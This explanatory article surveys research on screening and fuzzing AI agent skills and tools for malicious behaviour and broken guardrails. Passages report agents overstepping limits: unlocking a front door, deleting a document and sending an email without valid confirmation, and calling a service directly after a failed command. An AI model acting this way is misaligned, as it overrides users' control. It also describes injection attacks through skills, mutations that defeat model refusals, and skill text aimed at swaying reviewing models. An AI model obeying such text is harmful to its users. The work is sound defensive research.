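The first layer took 31 minutes to check 49,592 ClawHub skills on a $440 computer, and it passed about 86% of them. Hou and Yang estimate that reviewing the whole collection would cost $297, or about $0.006 per skill, compared with $496 to have a single model read every skill. The saving is smaller than 86% because each suspicious skill needs several model calls, which cost about $0.04 in total.

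### Rules with an optional model

Two large companies publish free scanners that combine rules with a model, but the user has to choose and set up the model. The chipmaker NVIDIA's scanner has 64 patterns in 16 categories, according to its guide, *SkillSpector*. The rules produce a risk score from 0 to 100. If the user has connected a model, the model then considers each finding in context, discards likely false alarms and explains the rest. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* describes how the model also compares what the skill claims to do with what its code appears to do. If the two don't match, the skill's author can change either the code or the description.

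NVIDIA puts SkillSpector's precision with language model review at about 87% but does not describe a test. SkillSpector is based on research by Liu and colleagues, and the figure may be the 86.7% they measured for SkillScan.

Cisco's scanner runs all the fixed checks first, then gives the model a list of the skill's files and the most serious findings, according to Cisco's *Architecture*. The model also reads SKILL.md and the scripts. It can review a skill even if the fixed checks found nothing wrong, so this isn't triage in SkillSieve's sense. A second model can then go through all the findings and remove likely false alarms.

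Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, ran both scanners with and without a model on 7,944 skills from MalSkillBench:

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
| :- | :- | :- |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 47.8% | 20.7% |
| SkillSpector with a model | 63.8% | 27.2% |
| Cisco, rules only | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| Cisco with a model | 90.7% | 46.0% |

In this test, the models found many more malicious skills but did not reduce false alarms. Precision stayed between 66% and 70% in all four cases. However, both scanners used small models, and a stronger one might be better at recognising innocent explanations.

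### Helping a small model judge

SkillLite, built by Ou and colleagues, is for organisations that want to review skills on their own machines, perhaps because the skills contain private code. A small model reviews skills poorly if it is given only the skill and a request for a verdict. Gemma4:e4b, which runs on a single graphics card, found only six of 157 malicious skills from real marketplaces this way.

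SkillLite leaves the searching to ordinary software. It works in four steps:

1. Fixed analyzers search every file for sensitive behavior, such as reading private files, contacting outside servers, running commands, hiding encoded content or skipping the user's approval.
2. The model reads SKILL.md and lists the skill's purpose and the access it should reasonably need.
3. SkillLite combines this list with the analyzers' findings in a report, along with the lines of text or code around each finding.
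4. The model judges the report. It considers whether each behavior is necessary, whether the files contain an innocent explanation, and whether several findings together make up an attack.

If the form-filling skill's script uploaded the form, the analyzers would report the upload, but the model's own list would include only reading and writing PDFs. The model would then have to decide whether anything in the skill justified the upload, which is a much narrower task than searching a whole folder for problems.

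The table shows how much this helped the same small model. MaliciousAgentSkillsBench contains the 157 real malicious skills and 299 harmless ones. SkillTrustBench is larger and also draws on public skills.

| Test set | Recall, model alone | Recall, SkillLite | Precision, SkillLite | Seconds per skill, SkillLite |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MalSkillBench | 47.4% | 86.9% | 94.4% | 27.4 |
| SkillTrustBench | 64.0% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 28.5 |
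| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench | 3.8% | 73.7% | 89.2% | 19.4 |

The result in the last row is somewhat uncertain. Yang and colleagues disputed many of these 157 labels, so some of SkillLite's misses may be correct verdicts. More than half of the skills also came from one author, so recall depends heavily on how SkillLite handled that author's template.

Ou and colleagues also removed parts of SkillLite to see which ones mattered. Without the fixed analyzers, recall on SkillTrustBench fell from 96.1% to 32.6%, and without the list of expected access it fell to 29.2%. Both results are below the 64.0% the model reached with no help. SkillLite instructs the model not to treat sensitive access alone as a sign of malice, which may make it too lenient when the rest of the evidence is missing, so the experiment probably overstates how much each part contributes.

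SkillLite is less accurate on skills that contain no code. On MalSkillBench, its F1 was 81.9% for these and 91.1% for skills in one programming language. On the real malicious skills the gap was wider, at 45.5% against 92.5%. This weakness matters because the main reason for using a model is to catch malicious instructions written in prose. The analyzers find fewer signals in prose, so the model has less evidence to judge.

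The choice of model also matters. With Mixtral-8x7B, an older model, SkillLite found only 31.2% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench.

### Training a model to give a score

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, trained a model specifically for this job. It has about two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and it writes no explanation. It reads SKILL.md followed by the statement "This AI agent skill is malicious", then rates three possibilities: the text supports the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. If the ratings are *z*ₑ, *z*꜀ and *z*ₙ, the skill's score is

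*s* = exp(*z*ₑ) / (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*꜀) + exp(*z*ₙ))

The score is close to 1 when "supports" is much higher than the other two. Skills that score above a chosen cut-off go to a human reviewer. Lowering the cut-off catches more malicious skills but also increases the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless skills that the detector flags.

Huang and colleagues split about 9,700 labeled skills into training and test sets in three ways. The easiest split was random. In the second, no malicious test skill belonged to a family (a group of similarly built skills) that the model had trained on. In the third, the test skills came from three sources absent from training.

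| Test skills | Recall at a cut-off of 0.5 | False-positive rate at 0.5 | False-positive rate at 99% recall |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Random division | 98.1% | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| Unseen attack families | 95.6% | 3.3% | 22.6% |
| Unseen sources | 97.3% | 36.0% | 50.5% |

The last column uses cut-offs chosen from the test results, but a marketplace would have to set its cut-off in advance. When Huang and colleagues did that, the false-positive rate was 20–24% for unseen families and 56–64% for unseen sources.

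SkillScreen's recall on new attacks stayed high even on unseen sources, but it misclassified harmless skills of an unfamiliar kind. One unseen source was Bhardwaj's generated test set, in which harmless and malicious skills share a template and differ only in their commands. For example, a harmless skill might check the free disk space where the malicious version deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless skills and all 90 malicious ones. GPT-5.5, a much larger general-purpose model, flagged none of the harmless ones.

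Huang and colleagues suggest training on harmless skills from more sources. That seems right, since nearly all the harmless skills they used to set the cut-off for this test came from one collection. Hou and Yang had a similar problem when they trained a simpler classifier on the signals from SkillSieve's first layer. Its F1 was 91.8% on their ordinary test but averaged 67.1% on skills by authors whose work was not in the training data.

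General-purpose models had the opposite weakness on the unseen families. Without examples in its instructions, GPT-5.5 flagged just 0.7% of harmless skills but found only 72.1% of the malicious ones. Adding eight examples raised recall to 87.9%. Any cut-off that reached 99% recall flagged at least 87% of the harmless skills, because the models gave only 13 to 60 different probabilities across nearly 2,000 skills, which left few cut-offs to choose from. Huang and colleagues note that asking a model repeatedly and averaging the answers would give finer scores.

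Having GPT-5.5 check the skills that SkillScreen flags cut the false-positive rate on unseen families to 0.6%, but recall fell to 71.8% because GPT-5.5 cleared many of the malicious skills that SkillScreen had caught.

That leaves human reviewers with many harmless skills to check. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. At the stricter cut-off, SkillScreen would flag about 99 malicious skills and 2,100 harmless ones, a precision of 4.5%. Huang and colleagues therefore describe it as a triage stage rather than an alarm.

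### Cost, consistency and unread code

Reviewing 1,000 skills cost between $4.30 and $8.80 with GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in Huang and colleagues' tests, and about $1 with smaller commercial models. A large marketplace could afford that, though it would have to pay again whenever skills were updated. Local models avoid the fee but take time. SkillScreen needs about four and a half minutes per 1,000 skills on part of one graphics card, while SkillLite takes 27 seconds per skill and would need more than 300 days to review a million on a single card. Existing scanners also may not work well with a small local model. When Ou and colleagues ran SkillSpector with Gemma4:e4b, so many reviews exceeded the five-minute limit that they switched to a commercial model.

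Model verdicts can also be inconsistent. Hou and Yang warn that the same model can give different answers about the same skill, even at the setting meant to make its output most predictable. For 242 of 1,947 skills, Grok's yes-or-no verdict conflicted with the probability it gave in the same answer.

Cisco's scanner can run the model several times and keep only the findings that appear in most runs, according to Cisco's *FAQ*. This reduces false alarms but can discard real threats. If each run has an independent 40% chance of detecting a threat, a three-run vote keeps the finding only about 35% of the time. SkillSieve handles disagreement by treating the skill as malicious until a person has reviewed it, which is safer for users but creates more work.

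Review by a language model can miss malicious code in files the model doesn't read. SkillScreen reads only SKILL.md, and its recall fell from 96.6% to 67.5% on a sample of malicious skills when the evidence was in bundled scripts instead. Huang and colleagues responded with a version that also reads the supporting files. It found 99.0% of malicious skills and flagged 0.33% of harmless ones, but the training and test skills all came from one collection. The original version did badly on skills from unfamiliar sources, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

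Reading every file still doesn't reveal what a skill will download later. Hou and Yang call this SkillSieve's main limitation and would add monitoring of skills as they run. Cisco warns users of its *Skill Scanner* that a scan with no findings does not show that a skill is safe, and that human review is still essential.

A skill's author may include text meant to influence the reviewing model's verdict. NVIDIA includes protections against this in the model's instructions but doesn't report how well they work. Huang and colleagues also told the general-purpose models to treat each skill as untrusted text. Attempts to persuade a model don't affect fixed rules, which is a reason to keep the rules' findings even when a model's verdict differs.

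## How are flaws in agents' tool code found by fuzzing?

Reading a skill with fixed rules or a language model can show that data might reach a dangerous operation, but a tester has to run the agent to find out whether it will send the data there. Fuzzing runs the agent on many generated inputs. Researchers have mostly fuzzed whole agent applications and MCP servers, whose tools are programs much like the scripts in a skill.

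### The greybox loop

Suppose a tester wants to fuzz `list_fields.py`, the script from the form-filling skill. An ordinary fuzzer works like this:

1. It starts with a few valid PDFs, called seeds.
2. It picks a seed and mutates it, for instance by changing some bytes.
3. It runs the script on the new file and records which parts of the code ran.
4. If the script crashes, the fuzzer reports the file. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed.
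5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until time runs out.

The version above is *greybox* fuzzing, which *SDLLMFuzz* (2026) calls the dominant approach. It works well because a file that gets slightly further into the program becomes the starting point for the next attempt. A *black-box* fuzzer skips the recording in step 3, and a *white-box* fuzzer analyses the program's logic in depth. OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

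Most of this loop works poorly on an agent. The input is a sentence, and changing random bytes in "please fill in my tax form" only produces typos. The record of which code ran is also less useful. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can run the same code to read a file as to overwrite one, because the model chooses between the two. The same sentence can also lead to different tool calls on different runs. And a successful attack rarely crashes anything, so the fuzzer needs an oracle other than crashes.

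### From a dangerous function to a request

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFuzz, the first fuzzer to look for such flaws in agents. (This is a different team from the one behind SkillScan.) AgentFuzz begins with static analysis, finding every call to a dangerous function on a fixed list and tracing back through the functions that lead to it.

In one flaw, a document-search tool ran part of the search text as Python code if the text met a certain condition. Programmers tend to give functions descriptive names, so a language model can read the function names along the call path and write a request that should make the agent choose that tool.

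The first request often fails. If the agent picked the wrong tool, a model rewrites the request. If the tool's own checks rejected the text, AgentFuzz calculates what text would pass them. It decides which request to work on next with a score:

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5/*x* − *P*

*S* is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target path. *x* is the number of steps left to the dangerous function, and *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz reuses the request or its path. A request rated 8 that stopped two steps short of the dangerous function, with a penalty of 0.3, scores 4 + 0.25 − 0.3 = 3.95.

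AgentFuzz scores each request partly by a model's rating, which is based on what the functions mean, and partly by the request's distance from the target function. The rating can add 5 points, but the distance adds at most 0.5 until the request reaches the function, so the rating matters most. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws with the full score, 27 without the rating, and 26 when it chose requests at random.

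Those 34 flaws were in 14 of the 20 popular open-source agents the team tested, which contained 828 calls to dangerous functions. Twenty-three of them received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. LLMSmith, an older static analysis tool, found only 10 of the 34 and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz raised none, because it reports a flaw only after a harmless test value has reached the dangerous function.

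AgentFuzz's recall is harder to judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report 97.1%, counting one missed flaw, which they found by checking 83 of the calls AgentFuzz had passed as safe. If the unchecked calls contained flaws at the same rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten in total and its recall would be nearer 80%, though one case is weak evidence for that rate. The missed flaw took two messages to trigger, and AgentFuzz tests one message at a time.

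Others have since adapted the method. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, looked for requests that exhaust an agent's computing resources and found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, scanned 39,884 repositories of MCP servers and confirmed 106 flaws, 67 of which have CVE numbers. They don't count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run commands.

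### Chains of tools

Some dangers appear only when an agent uses several tools in a row. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug:

| Tool | Receives | Passes on |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Web search | The user's request | The address of a result |
| Download | The address | The contents of the file |
| Write file | The contents | A script saved on the computer |
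| Execute | The script's location | The effects of running it |

Each step makes sense for the task, but together they turn text from an unknown website into a program running on the user's computer, although the user asked for nothing harmful. A test of the last tool alone could easily miss this, because that tool's input is only the location of a file.

ChainFuzzer searches for such chains backwards, starting with tools that can run commands or code, send web requests, fill in templates or query databases. The tool's input must also be able to affect that operation, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't qualify.

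It then identifies which other tools could supply that input. Two tools are linked directly if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, and indirectly if one saves data that the other later reads or runs. Many of the resulting chains of tools would never occur in practice, so a model discards those that don't form a plausible task.

Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 open-source agents, including OpenClaw, with 998 tools in total. It found 199 tools with a dangerous operation and 2,388 chains leading to them. In a manual check of 200 chains, every link was correct in 183 (91.5%). The check didn't measure how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed.

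ChainFuzzer must next get the agent to follow a chain. A model writes a request, and ChainFuzzer records each tool call the agent makes, with its inputs, result and any error. A model compares this trace with the intended chain and identifies what went wrong. For example, the agent may have tried to execute a file it had never saved, or stopped to ask for permission. ChainFuzzer then edits the part of the request that caused the failure and changes the rest as little as possible.

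It accepts a request once the agent follows the whole chain five times in a row. In a test on 200 chains, agents followed the chain in 27.05% of runs with the first version of the request and in 95.45% with the repaired version.

Because a chain that the agent can follow isn't necessarily a vulnerability, ChainFuzzer next places a hostile test value where untrusted data could enter, in the user's request or in content a tool reads. It reports a finding only if the oracle for that kind of operation detects a failure. The report includes the request, the test value and the trace, so a developer can reproduce the problem. Models often refuse the test value, but varying its form raised the success rate from 18.2% to 88.6% on a sample of confirmed vulnerabilities.

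ChainFuzzer's oracles vary in strictness. For code, templates and database queries, ChainFuzzer must detect the test value taking effect. For commands, the value only has to reach the function that would run it. Commands are the largest group, with 121 findings.

### How much the 365 findings show

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of those vulnerabilities (82.74%) require more than one tool. With the chain search turned off, it found only 63. This is good evidence that testing tools one at a time misses many ways to attack an agent.

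The 365 findings may come from fewer than 365 separate mistakes in the code. They end in at most 199 tools, so many must share a final tool, and repairing one tool could remove several findings. Wu and colleagues recommend putting checks in that final tool, for example by having it refuse a command built from outside content.

The findings also differ in who could exploit them. In 225 cases, the hostile input comes from the agent's user, which is serious if the agent runs on a company's server but less so if it runs on the user's laptop. In the other 140, it comes from outside content, such as a web page. These cases are closer to the threat from a third-party skill, where the user is the victim.

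Researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. By Sun and colleagues' rule, the execute tool in the example isn't vulnerable, because it is meant to run code. Wu and colleagues would say the vulnerability is in the whole chain. Their view seems more useful to someone who wants to know whether an agent is safe, but it means ChainFuzzer's total can't be compared directly with VIPER-MCP's.

### Leaving the model out

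A fuzzer can call the tools directly instead of persuading a model to call them. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) do this for MCP servers in *ToFu*. They argue that a tool should treat all input from a model as untrusted, since an attacker may have influenced the model.

ToFu bases its oracles on the tool's description. If a tool is described as opening "a file within the workspace", ToFu gives it locations outside the workspace and monitors which files it opens. The tool fails if it opens a file outside the workspace, even if nothing crashes. A language model selects suitable checks from a set of 74 and writes the first inputs, which ordinary greybox fuzzing then mutates.

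This lets ToFu run a typical tool more than 40 times a second, or over 2,000 times in the minute it allows for each tool. On 273 servers, it reported 508 possible bugs. Ananto and colleagues reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers.

Most of the flaws ToFu found are probably less serious than those AgentFuzz found. In 173 cases, the tool copied hostile text into its output or its logs without making it safe. Another 64 let a caller reach files outside the permitted folder, and three let a caller run commands. ToFu also doesn't test whether a model would ever send the hostile input.

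Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on the same 273 servers, and it confirmed 11 exploits. Four were in tools meant to run code. Sun and colleagues say they exclude such tools, so the automatic part of VIPER-MCP evidently doesn't always exclude them. ToFu reported nothing on those four servers.

Direct fuzzing can cause damage, so it should be done in a sandbox. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another started processes without limit.

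### Testing the agent itself

VeriGrey tests the agent instead of its tools. It checks whether hostile text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a skill, can make the agent act against its user.

VeriGrey uses the sequence of tool calls as feedback because which code ran is a poor measure of an agent's behavior. Suppose the agent normally searches for a file, reads it and edits it. If a new version of the hostile text makes it also open a web page, VeriGrey keeps that version as a seed, even if the attack fails. It gives the seed one further mutation for each of three things: a tool the agent hadn't used before, a new step from one tool to another, and a new sequence overall. A language model writes the mutations and adapts them to the user's task.

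Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4.1 running the agent, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attackers' goals, compared with 37.7% for a black-box fuzzer the team built as a baseline. VeriGrey's success rate fell to 59.6% without the tool-call feedback and to 44.0% without the adaptation to the user's task. The feedback helped most on hard goals, which usually take more steps.

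The best defence tested against VeriGrey had the model choose the tools it needed before starting, then blocked all the others. On a third of the benchmark, this cut VeriGrey's success rate from 69.7% to 17.4% and hardly affected the agent's ordinary work.

The team then turned to OpenClaw. From 74 skills that scanners had flagged, they chose ten whose malicious behavior would be visible in the agent's actions, and wrote an oracle for each. They tested the original skills, then let VeriGrey alter them, with up to 20 runs per skill:

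| Model running OpenClaw | Original skills that worked | Altered skills that worked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The models resisted nearly all of the original skills, but this protection was fragile. A marketplace therefore shouldn't treat a malicious skill as harmless because one agent refused to follow it. The results don't measure how likely a particular malicious skill is to succeed, because VeriGrey had many attempts and needed only one success. The sample was small and hand-picked, and eight of the ten skills used the same basic method, a malicious installation.

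### What these methods miss in skills

AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and VIPER-MCP need source code for their static analysis. Skills usually provide it, since the scripts come in the folder. Getting the code to run is harder. Ananto and colleagues prepared 482 servers for testing, but only 273 had a tool that ran successfully, and many of the rest needed a login or an outside service. A skill that manages someone's email would have the same problem.

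Cost also limits fuzzing. ChainFuzzer used about 6 million tokens per agent, or roughly 121,000 per tool, while a model that reviews a SKILL.md of the recommended maximum length reads about 5,000. Fuzzing this way therefore makes more sense for popular skills, or for those that a cheaper check has flagged, than for every skill in a large marketplace.

Most of these fuzzers also depend on a list of dangerous functions. LLMSmith listed only three, so it missed 16 of the flaws AgentFuzz found. A longer list helps with scripts but does little for a skill made mostly of prose. The agent can carry out a harmful instruction in the prose with its own email tool, even when that tool works as intended.

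ChainFuzzer's oracle for web requests checks for connections to internal addresses, which an outsider shouldn't be able to reach, so it would not flag a request that sends a user's tax form to an ordinary public website. VeriGrey can detect this kind of theft, but only if the tester has written an oracle for it.

ChainFuzzer also builds its chains from the tools of one application, so it isn't designed to find separately published skills that are harmful only in combination. None of these fuzzers turn a skill's own rules into oracles, so they wouldn't detect an agent ignoring the form-filling skill's rule "never overwrite the original".

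## How does fuzzing find skills that break their own safety rules?

*No Attack Required* presents SEFZ, a fuzzer that turns a skill's own guardrails into oracles, or checks for whether the agent has broken a rule. It then searches for ordinary requests that lead the agent to break those rules. Li and colleagues used SEFZ to test a ClawHub skill in a sandbox and found that a smart-home agent unlocked a front door without confirmation at a simulated user's request.

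The smart-home skill had two faults. Its script asked for confirmation by waiting for someone to type an answer, but agents run scripts with no keyboard attached. When the script couldn't read an answer, it continued as if the user had confirmed. The skill also had a general command for controlling any device, which skipped both the confirmation and a list of blocked devices, and the agent used this command. Because of these faults, an ordinary request could also operate alarms and garage doors without confirmation. After Li and colleagues reported the problem, the marketplace marked it as urgent and temporarily hid the skill.

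A skill for Coda, an online document service, required explicit confirmation "in interactive mode" before deleting anything. When the simulated user asked the agent to delete a document, the agent decided that it wasn't in interactive mode and used an option meant for automated scripts, which skips the confirmation. The skill's instructions for publishing documents also used a command with a confirmation option, but the bundled program had no such command. The agent's first attempt to publish failed, so it published the document by contacting Coda's servers directly.

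In all these cases the user was honest and nobody had tampered with the skill or the agent's software.

### Recording what the agent did

SEFZ records each run as an *annotated trace*, a graph of events and the links between them. An event can be the use of a skill, a tool call, access to a resource such as a file, or a request for permission. A link means that one event triggered another, passed data to it or came before it. SEFZ then labels the events, using five basic labels:

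| Label | What the event does | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| tainted | Handles data from the user or another outside source | Receiving a request to fill in a form |
| sens | Reads or produces sensitive data | Opening a tax return |
| ask | Asks the user to confirm | Checking before replacing a file |
| exec | Changes something | Saving or deleting a file |
| cred | Reads or sends login material | Reading an API key |

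Some labels follow from a tool's definition. For example, a "delete" web request gets the exec label. Other labels depend on the data in the run. The tainted label, for instance, spreads from the user's message to every event that receives data from it.

A guardrail becomes a *reachability goal*, which describes the kind of path that would break the rule. (It is the fuzzer's goal to reach such a path, not the skill's.) Each goal has three parts:

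φ = (source labels, sink labels, gate labels)

A run violates the rule if its trace contains a chain of linked events that starts at the source and ends at the sink without passing through the gate. SEFZ has three templates. The most useful one covers unconfirmed actions:

φᵤ = ({tainted}, {exec}, {ask})

One template covers a user's request that leads to a change without the agent asking for confirmation. The other two cover sensitive data that reaches an outside action and outside input that reaches login credentials.

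### From a sentence to a goal

Suppose a skill contains the rule "Deletes require user confirmation". SEFZ converts it as follows:

1. A language model reads the rule and fills in four slots. The action is destructive, it is the sink of the chain, the gate is ask, and the specific type of action is deletion.
2. Ordinary code looks up the first two answers. A destructive action in the sink position selects the unconfirmed-action template.
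3. The code replaces the general exec label with a narrower one for deletions, exec_delete, so that creating a folder won't count as a violation.
4. The finished goal is ({tainted}, {exec_delete}, {ask}).

Li and colleagues build each goal from four filled-in slots instead of asking the model to write it directly, because a mistake in a goal affects every test that uses it. A person can check the slots quickly, and the remaining steps give the same answer every time.

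The basic definition of the goal misses some real failures. In one case, a Google Workspace skill required the agent to show the user a plan and get a "yes" before sending an email. The agent showed a summary and asked for confirmation. The simulated user replied, "I'm not going to generate that content", but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had implicitly confirmed by supplying the subject and body. This run would pass under the basic definition because the chain includes an ask event. SEFZ therefore splits the ask label into four separate labels for the question, a clear yes, a vague yes and a refusal.

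The reply in the email case sounds more like a language model declining to write something than a person who has changed their mind, and SEFZ uses a language model to play the user. The agent was still wrong to send the email without approval, but this case is weaker evidence than the lock case of what happens in normal use.

The templates also fit "ask first" rules better than outright bans. In Li and colleagues' example, the rule "API keys must never be transmitted" becomes a goal with ask as its gate, so a run in which the user approved the transmission would pass, even though the rule allows no exceptions. The form-filling skill's rule "never overwrite the original" would raise another problem, because the label for writing files doesn't distinguish replacing the original from saving a new copy. SEFZ has other labels, including one for forbidden file locations, that might handle this.

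### Searching for a request that breaks the rule

SEFZ starts with seeds, which are scripts for short conversations between a user and the agent. In some seeds, the user only asks for one of the skill's functions, such as listing documents. In others, the user tests a guardrail directly or makes a broad request, such as "Clean up my workspace", that might lead the agent to a restricted action.

A language model then rewrites one of the user's messages. It can do this in 16 ways, which Li and colleagues group into four families:

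| Family | What the new message does | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Confirmation weakening | Answers a request for confirmation vaguely | "I suppose so, probably." |
| Precondition skipping | Implies that a required step is unnecessary or already done | "Continuing from this morning." |
| Action reframing | Describes a restricted action in other words | "Take care of file X for me." |
| Resource redirection | Names a destination or value close to a stated limit | "Transfer $99.99 to merchant." |

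A separate model rejects messages that look like attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. SEFZ runs each remaining conversation three times with OpenClaw in a fresh sandbox, for up to eight turns. Actions with outside effects, such as sending an email, are only simulated. SEFZ merges the three traces, checks them against every goal, and gives the result a *proximity score*:

- 0 if no event has the source label
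- 1/3 if the source is present but the sink isn't
- 2/3 if both are present but no ungated chain connects them
- 1 if an ungated chain connects them, which is a violation

For the deletion rule, the user's request is the source, so nearly every run scores at least 1/3. A run in which the agent gets the user's confirmation before deleting the document scores 2/3. The score can therefore steer the search towards requests that make the agent delete something, but it can't measure how close the agent came to skipping the confirmation. A separate record of which earlier messages the agent accepted or rejected provides that information. The model is given examples from this record when it writes new messages, so it can aim for the boundary between accepted and rejected ones.

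SEFZ also rewards *novelty*, the share of a trace's features that no earlier trace contained. A feature is a combination of an event type, a link type and a label. If two of a trace's five features are new, its novelty is 0.4. The total reward gives proximity a weight of 0.7:

*R* = 0.7 × proximity + 0.3 × novelty

With a proximity of 2/3 and a novelty of 0.4, the reward is 0.467 + 0.12, or about 0.59. If the reward is above the median reward so far, SEFZ keeps the conversation as a new seed.

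The reward also influences which kind of rewriting SEFZ tries next, through a method called *Thompson sampling*. SEFZ chooses among five options: the four families and a group of operators for general safety goals that it applies to every skill. For each option it keeps a Beta distribution, which describes how likely different values between 0 and 1 are for that option's usual reward. Every option starts at Beta(1, 1), where all values are equally likely. After a reward of *R*, SEFZ adds *R* to the first number and 1 − *R* to the second. In the example:

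Beta(1, 1) → Beta(1 + 0.59, 1 + 0.41) = Beta(1.59, 1.41)

The mean rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. Before each test, SEFZ draws a random value from each option's distribution and uses the option with the highest value. It tends to pick options that have worked well, but an option with few trials has a wide distribution, so SEFZ sometimes picks it even if its early reward was low.

Li and colleagues also mention a bonus of 50 for a first violation and 10 for a repeat. The update above works only for rewards between 0 and 1, because a reward of 50 would make the second number negative. They don't explain how SEFZ reconciles these bonuses with the update.

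SEFZ stops after 50 tests of a skill, after 15 in a row with no new violation, or once it has covered all the guardrails.

### What SEFZ found on ClawHub

On 7 March 2026, Li and colleagues collected all 13,433 skills on ClawHub. A keyword search for terms such as "confirm", "forbidden" and "credential" left 3,890. A language model then selected skills that had explicit safety rules, could change something, handled sensitive resources and included working code. Removing duplicates left 402.

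SEFZ found at least one violation in 120 of these skills (29.9%). The rate was highest for communication skills (34.7%) and for security and authentication skills (34.3%), and no category was below 19%. Testing took an average of 11 minutes per skill, or about 74 hours for the whole set. SEFZ found 78% of the violations within 15 minutes and the rest within 25.

The 402 skills make up only 3% of the marketplace. The team chose them because they both had safety rules and could do damage, so the 29.9% is not an estimate for skills in general. Many of the other skills have no guardrails to break, but that does not make them safer.

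Li and colleagues describe violations in 26 of the skills as previously unknown and exploitable, and reported them to the skills' maintainers and to OpenClaw. Three had been confirmed when they submitted the paper. The low number may only mean that volunteers reply slowly, but most of the findings still lack independent confirmation. The paper also gives no clear rule for what separates these 26 skills from the other 94.

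To see which parts of SEFZ mattered, the team ran four versions on the same 50 skills:

| Version | Skills with a violation | Tests before the first violation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Full SEFZ | 17 | 5 |
| No record of accepted and rejected messages | 12 | 6.5 |
| Random choice instead of Thompson sampling | 11 | 9 |
| Fixed paraphrases instead of model-written messages | 8 | 14 |

Messages written by a model made the largest difference. Fixed paraphrases still exposed nearly half as many skills as the full system, which suggests that many guardrails fail without much searching. The gap between 12 and 11 is too small to mean anything, especially since Li and colleagues don't report repeated trials. No version removes only the proximity score, so its own contribution is unknown.

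### Six faults in how people write guardrails

Li and colleagues then looked through the violations by hand and found six recurring faults:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Modality mismatch | The rule assumes either a person at a keyboard or a fully automatic script | A typed confirmation always fails, so the agent adds an option that skips it |
| Incomplete scope | The rule protects some dangerous operations and leaves out others | A remote-login skill requires confirmation to add a computer but not to remove one |
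| Undefined terms | Words such as "confirm" or "sensitive" have no stated meaning | An agent treats naming a software package as verifying its source |
| Missing resources | The rule relies on a script, tool or list that doesn't exist | A security-audit skill lacks its data-collection script, so the agent writes its own and runs it |
| Detached constraints | The warning appears long after the instruction it applies to | A cryptocurrency skill presents a command as a quick first step and calls it destructive only later |
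| Contradictory rules | The agent can't follow all of the rules at once | A payment skill bans collecting personal data but requires a name, email address and phone number |

The lock case has the first two faults, since the typed confirmation couldn't work and the general command had no protection. The email case is an example of undefined terms, because the skill didn't specify that only a "yes" given after the summary would count, or what the agent should do after a refusal.

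Li and colleagues say the six faults explain most of the failures, but they give counts for only three: five violations each for modality mismatch and missing resources, and ten skills with detached constraints. Those three could account for at most 20 of the 120 skills. The list is useful to skill writers, but it doesn't show which faults are most common.

Their main advice is to write rules that someone could test. For example, a rule should list the accepted replies instead of saying "Confirm when appropriate", which gives an agent nothing definite to do. They also recommend separate instructions for a person at a keyboard, an automatic script and an agent, because an agent has no keyboard but can usually reach its user through chat. Besides better wording, the smart-home skill needed a script that treated a failed prompt as a refusal and applied the same checks to both commands.

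### Could a careful reader have found the same flaws?

Li and colleagues argue that static review often can't reveal these violations. As evidence, they had Claude Opus 4.6, a different model from the one in their tests, rate how clear and specific each guardrail was. In 46 of the 120 skills with violations (38%), it rated every guardrail as well written.

This shows that a well-phrased rule can still fail. It is weaker evidence against static review as a whole, because the model rated only the wording of the rules, while a reviewer can also compare them with the scripts. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 282 skills without violations received the same rating. If a much larger share of them did, clear wording would still be a useful sign that a skill follows its rules.

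ClawHub's model reviewer seems to have found one of the lock skill's faults just by reading the skill. On 16 February 2026, nearly three weeks before Li and colleagues collected their skills, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) marked a Home Assistant skill as suspicious because its confirmation prompt would count as approved when no one could type an answer, and suggested a fix. Li and colleagues don't name the skill they tested, but its rules, four-step confirmation procedure and faulty line match those of the Home Assistant skill. The published review doesn't mention the general command that the agent used.

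Gen Agent Trust Hub's *coda* (2026), an audit shown on skills.sh, rated a Coda skill low risk on 13 February and listed its confirmation for deletions as a safety feature. This may be the skill in the SEFZ example, since the bundled scripts have the same name, and if so, the audit missed the flaw. The audit was mainly looking for malicious behavior, and it may well have been right about that.

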